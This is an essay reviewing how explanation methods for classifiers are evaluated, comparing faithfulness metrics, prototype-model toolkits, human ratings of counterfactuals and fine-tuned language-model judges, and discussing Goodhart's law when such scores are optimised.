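*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely linked features, like the hummingbird's throat and back, can be faithful, stable and complete. If one trained classifier relies more on the throat and an equally good one relies more on the back, a faithful ranking has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the classifiers, unless it leaves the order of the two features open and is therefore incomplete.

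To find out what would happen if a feature changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs, which is also how one checks a counterfactual. This requires no ground-truth explanation, because the model's outputs are the answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to detect that an output is sensitive to a feature, assuming the output can't change faster than the feature does. If a 5% change in one feature can move the output by at least 1%, five random trials will detect this with a probability of about 92%. For ten features that may act together, similar certainty takes roughly 20,000 trials.

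## Whether automatic scores agree with one another and with people

A developer choosing between two explanation methods rarely has a known right answer or the money for a user study, so they usually compute a score. The score is a safe basis for the choice only if other scores for the same property would rank the methods in the same order, and if it is related to what people need from an explanation.

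### Five measures of faithfulness

In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues compared five measures of faithfulness, their word for correctness. They applied these measures to six feature importance methods, nine image classifiers and five film review classifiers.

- **MoRF** (most relevant first) is the average fall in the classifier's output during incremental deletion.
- **ABPC** also runs the deletion in reverse order and measures the area between the two curves.
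- **Infidelity** changes random parts of the input and measures how badly the importance values predict the effect, so a lower value is better.
- **PScore** compares the explanation for one classifier with the average explanation for many classifiers.
- **SynScore** uses classifiers trained on pictures in which a planted patch determines the label, and checks whether the heatmap marks the patch.

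The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

| Heatmap | MoRF | ABPC | PScore | Infidelity | SynScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | not applicable | 3.015 | 0.078 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on three measures, Integrated Gradients ranks first on MoRF, and SmoothGrad ranks first on infidelity. Grad-CAM is far better than a random heatmap on ABPC, where it ranks first, but only slightly better than random on MoRF, where it ranks last of the three methods.

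Across all the image and text classifiers, MoRF had a correlation of 0.29 with ABPC and almost none with PScore or infidelity. ABPC, PScore and infidelity agreed better with one another, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 after adjusting for infidelity's reversed scale. Li and colleagues call these correlations strong, while Liedeker and colleagues cite the same benchmark as evidence that faithfulness measures correlate weakly. Even a correlation of 0.59 means one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, which is too little to use them interchangeably.

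Some of this disagreement is reasonable, since MoRF depends only on whether the top-ranked features matter, while ABPC also depends on whether the bottom-ranked ones don't. PScore has a more serious problem, because a method gets a high PScore by producing the same heatmap for every classifier. An edge detector would get a perfect PScore without using any classifier. PScore's agreement with another measure is therefore weak evidence that either one measures correctness.

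### Testing the measures themselves

Without a known right answer, nobody can check directly whether a measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, check whether it is reliable instead. They make two kinds of change to the input or to the network's weights:

1. A slight change that leaves the predicted class the same. The scores, and the order in which they rank the explanation methods, should stay the same too.
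2. A disruptive change that alters the predicted class. The scores should then get worse.

They tested ten measures on ImageNet with three explanation methods. The table shows five of the measures. The second and third columns give results for changes to the input, and the last column combines all the tests, including changes to the weights. A perfect measure would score 1 in every column.

| Measure | Ranks unchanged after a slight change | Scores worse after a disruptive change | Overall |
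|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Randomising the model | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Pointing Game | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Entropy of the heatmap | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Pixel-Flipping and Faithfulness Correlation are both meant to measure faithfulness, but Pixel-Flipping, a form of incremental deletion, had the highest overall score of the ten measures and Faithfulness Correlation had the lowest. The rankings from Faithfulness Correlation were about as stable as random rankings, which agree on a third of the places on average when there are three methods to rank. MoRF and ABPC can disagree because they measure slightly different things, but that doesn't explain why the rankings from a single measure vary.

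Entropy, which measures how spread out a heatmap is, always ranked the methods in the same order, but its score usually did not worsen when the researchers disrupted the input. It is a stable measure of simplicity but does not measure whether a heatmap is accurate. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable measure is not necessarily a valid one.

The Pointing Game checks whether a heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside an outline of the object. When the researchers disrupted the network's weights, the Pointing Game score got worse in only about 3% of cases. They suspect that large outlines are the reason, since the brightest pixel of almost any heatmap can fall inside the outline of a bird that fills the picture.

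Newer studies have found similar disagreements, such as those between Kareem and colleagues' plausibility measures and between Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' two scores for LIME.

### Two toolkits for prototypes

Part-prototype models have their own measures. Schlinge and colleagues collected 22 of them, including 13 new ones, in a software library called QuanProto. They used it to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on images of birds (CUB), car models and animals against varied backgrounds (NICO), and on a task where the classifier lists an animal's visible attributes (AWA2).

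PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets and did best on most measures of continuity and contrastivity. Its prototypes moved least when the researchers changed the colours, added noise and compressed the picture, and different prototypes matched different places. This result follows partly from PIP-Net's training, which uses altered versions of each picture.

A researcher could call either ProtoPool or PIP-Net the more compact model, depending on the measure or dataset chosen. On the bird dataset, ProtoPool had only 205 prototypes in total, compared with 858 for PIP-Net and 2,000 for ProtoPNet, but a typical picture activated 168 of ProtoPool's prototypes and only 68 of PIP-Net's. On NICO, the order for active prototypes reversed, with 3 for ProtoPool, 16 for ProtoPNet and 71 for PIP-Net.

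The most important conflict is over what the prototypes mean. Schlinge and colleagues conclude from PIP-Net's contrastivity scores that its prototypes represent distinct, meaningful parts. Yet when they checked which body parts each prototype covered across the whole test set of birds, all the models did badly and PIP-Net was only slightly better than the others. Two prototypes can match different places in every picture even if one matches a wing in the first picture and a head in the second. PIP-Net's high purity score was based on only the ten best matches for each prototype. PIP-Net also didn't score best on every measure of how understandable the prototypes were, since ProtoPNet's prototypes covered the least background.

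These results are for weakened versions of the models. All three were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on birds and cars than in their original papers, and PIP-Net used a 7 by 7 grid of locations instead of its usual finer grid.

Unlike QuanProto, the ProtoScore toolkit tests correctness, though its definition is unusual. ProtoScore, presented in *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025), covers models whose prototypes are whole examples, such as a typical heartbeat. It scores correctness by counting how often the classifier gives an input and the prototype assigned to it the same class.

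Monke and colleagues chose this definition because the usual alternative, comparing the prototypes with ones planted in synthetic data, would fail prototypes that accurately describe a model that has learned the data badly. But their definition makes correctness the same as fidelity, which Nauta and colleagues count under completeness. Suppose a classifier recognises ducks by the water, and the prototype for a new photograph is another duck on a pond. Both pictures get the label "duck", so the explanation scores perfectly, although a viewer would probably conclude that the classifier relied on the bird.

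Prototypes can get the right class without representing the data. On a dataset of heartbeats, three models using a method called MSP scored a perfect 1.00 for correctness but 0.00 for input completeness, which is the share of clusters in the data that have a prototype near their centre. ProtoScore averages nine scores into a total, and all three models ranked below a model using another method, MAP, that scored only 0.69 for correctness. Monke and colleagues warn that the total can hide a weakness that matters for a particular use.

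The two toolkits also use the same words for different tests. QuanProto tests completeness by adding noise outside the region an explanation highlights and checking whether the prototype's similarity score changes. ProtoScore treats completeness as guaranteed by design and doesn't test it. A model could therefore score well on "completeness" or "correctness" in one paper and badly in another, and both results could be correct.

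### How people rated 85 counterfactuals

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether automatic measures of counterfactuals agree with people's opinions of them. They took 85 valid counterfactuals from three datasets, in which a classifier predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease. They recruited 167 people online, who each rated 12 counterfactuals, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

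Participants saw a table with the original input, the counterfactual and the changes highlighted. They then rated on a four-point scale whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. People who gave a good rating on one question tended to do so on the others, so the researchers averaged the five ratings into an overall rating.

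They compared the ratings with seven measures:

- the number of changed features;
- the distance from the original input;
- the distance from real training examples;
- the diversity of the changes, meaning how independent the changed features are of one another;
- the oracle score, which is high if a second classifier also puts the counterfactual in the target class;
- the trust score, which is high if the counterfactual lies much closer to real examples of the target class than to those of any other class;
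- completeness, meaning how much of the model's feature importance the changes cover.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating, at 0.31. This correlation would remain significant after correcting for the testing of seven measures, but it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. Every other correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value.

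The overall figures hide large differences between the datasets.

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64 for number of changes, both distances and diversity |
| Obesity | 30 | +0.37 to +0.52 for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | none significant |

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred explanations with few, small changes for mushrooms, but more comprehensive ones for obesity. Such opposite preferences could cancel out when they pooled the datasets.

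The direction of these preferences is uncertain. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers used the raw numbers, a positive correlation means that a higher score went with a worse rating, and every preference above is the opposite of what they report. The average ratings suggest that they did use raw numbers, since understandability has the lowest, 1.87, which on a reversed scale would be surprisingly bad for a short table with the changes highlighted. Reversing the scale would not affect the size of the correlations or the finding that they vary between datasets.

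Combining the measures barely helped to predict people's ratings. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on counterfactuals it had not been fitted to. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The average *R*² was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. When random forests predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, one combination of three measures reached 0.33, but the best of 127 attempts will look good partly by luck. Using more than three or four measures made the predictions worse.

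This is good evidence that none of the seven measures can replace people's ratings in general, but it doesn't show that the measures are unrelated to the ratings. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and would often have missed one of 0.3. Participants also agreed poorly with one another, and noise in the ratings lowers their correlation with every measure. If half of the variation in the average ratings were noise, even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only about 0.7.

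All the counterfactuals came from the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, which favours small changes and typical members of the target class. A study that also included worse counterfactuals might have found stronger correlations, because people would have had more obvious differences to rate. The participants were also lay people, who may have had opinions about diet but little idea what a change in a clinical measurement meant.

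### Predicting the ratings with a language model

In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues wrote 30 counterfactual scenarios based on the output of real methods and deliberately changed some to make them unfair, unrealistic or contradictory. For example, some recommended that a person change their age or lower their level of education. For the resulting dataset, CounterEval, 206 people rated every scenario on eight criteria, including feasibility, fairness, trust and overall satisfaction. The researchers discarded ten people's ratings as unreliable. Average satisfaction ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 on a six-point scale, a much wider spread than in the study by Liedeker and colleagues.

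They then fine-tuned language models on the ratings, that is, trained existing models further on a small set of examples. Given a scenario and one criterion, each model had to predict whether the average rating was low, medium or high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Scenarios partly seen in training | Six unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, not fine-tuned | 63% | 58% |
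| Llama 3 70B, not fine-tuned | 57% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 85% | 81% |

The 81% is the fairer figure, because in the other test the model had already learned how people rated the same scenarios on other criteria, and most of the criteria were strongly correlated. But six scenarios with eight criteria make only 48 predictions, so the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. These language models are also old, and newer ones would probably do better.

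Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the unseen scenarios from 50% to 88% for satisfaction, but left it at 50% for trust, which is how strongly people believe that the suggested change would bring about the outcome. Neither the participants nor the language model could check whether it would, because neither had access to a classifier.

Such a model can detect that "be ten years younger" is useless advice, which a distance formula cannot. Its main limit as a judge is that it could rate a false explanation as highly as a true one, or higher. For example, if a bank's classifier requires an income of €46,000, the explanation "an income of €40,000 would have been enough" is false, but it could get a better predicted rating than the true one because the raise is smaller.

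Domnich and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to imitate four individual participants. Its accuracy was about 90% for three of them and 66% for the fourth. Averaging ratings can therefore hide participants whose preferences are different or less consistent.

### What a low correlation means

Whether a low correlation with people's ratings counts against a measure depends on what the measure is for. A heatmap that correctly highlights the pond should pass a test of correctness even if people rate it badly. The faithfulness measures in *M4* therefore don't need to match people's ratings, but they need to agree with one another more than they did, or at least differ for known reasons.

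Disagreement with people's ratings is harder to excuse in the seven measures that Liedeker and colleagues tested. Researchers prefer counterfactuals with few changes, for example, because they assume people find them easier to understand and act on. If ratings of understandability and satisfaction don't improve with fewer changes, that assumption needs other support. It could still be true, because ratings are a poor guide to what people learn, as the studies by Hase and Bansal and by Kuhl and colleagues showed.

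A better test would therefore compare these measures with what people can do after seeing the explanation, such as predicting the classifier's next decision or finding a change that would get the loan approved. Neither the 85 counterfactuals nor the 30 scenarios included such a task.

### Training on the scores

Some researchers want to use automatic scores to improve models and explanations as well as to evaluate them. Schlinge and colleagues plan to use QuanProto to tune new prototype models, and Monke and colleagues suggest optimising models for chosen combinations of properties. Domnich and colleagues propose putting their fine-tuned language model inside the search for counterfactuals, where it would replace a person giving feedback on each one.

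Optimising explanations for an automatic score is much quicker than asking people to judge them. Counterfactual methods have always done this to some extent, since they minimise the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and researchers later use that distance to compare the methods.

The objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Domnich and colleagues themselves warn that a method could learn to produce explanations the language model rates highly rather than ones that help people.

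A model's total on ProtoScore can rise without its explanations getting any better. One of the MAP models for heartbeats has a total score of 0.66. Suppose a developer divides every number in its latent representation by ten and has the following layers multiply them by ten again. The classifier's outputs and the prototypes that people see stay the same, but all the latent distances are now a tenth as long. By the published formulas, the score for confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and the score for consistency from 0.46 to 0.93, because both increase as distances shrink. Contrastivity, which increases with distance, falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The total rises to about 0.72, higher than that of any model in the heartbeat comparison. A training procedure that rewarded the total could find this shortcut without the developer noticing.

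The objection is weaker when the score directly measures what people want. A search that aims for validity does no harm, because validity just means that the counterfactual reaches the target class. PIP-Net's training for stable matches also seems to have improved the prototypes, since they stayed in place under noise and compression. But the same training didn't ensure that each prototype stood for one body part, and a developer who looked only at stability would have missed this.

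A method trained on one score therefore needs a different test, preferably one that fails in different ways. If the method was trained to score well with a language model, researchers should run its counterfactuals through the classifier to check that they are valid, then test them with people doing a task. A second score from the same toolkit is a poor substitute if both scores depend on the same latent distances.
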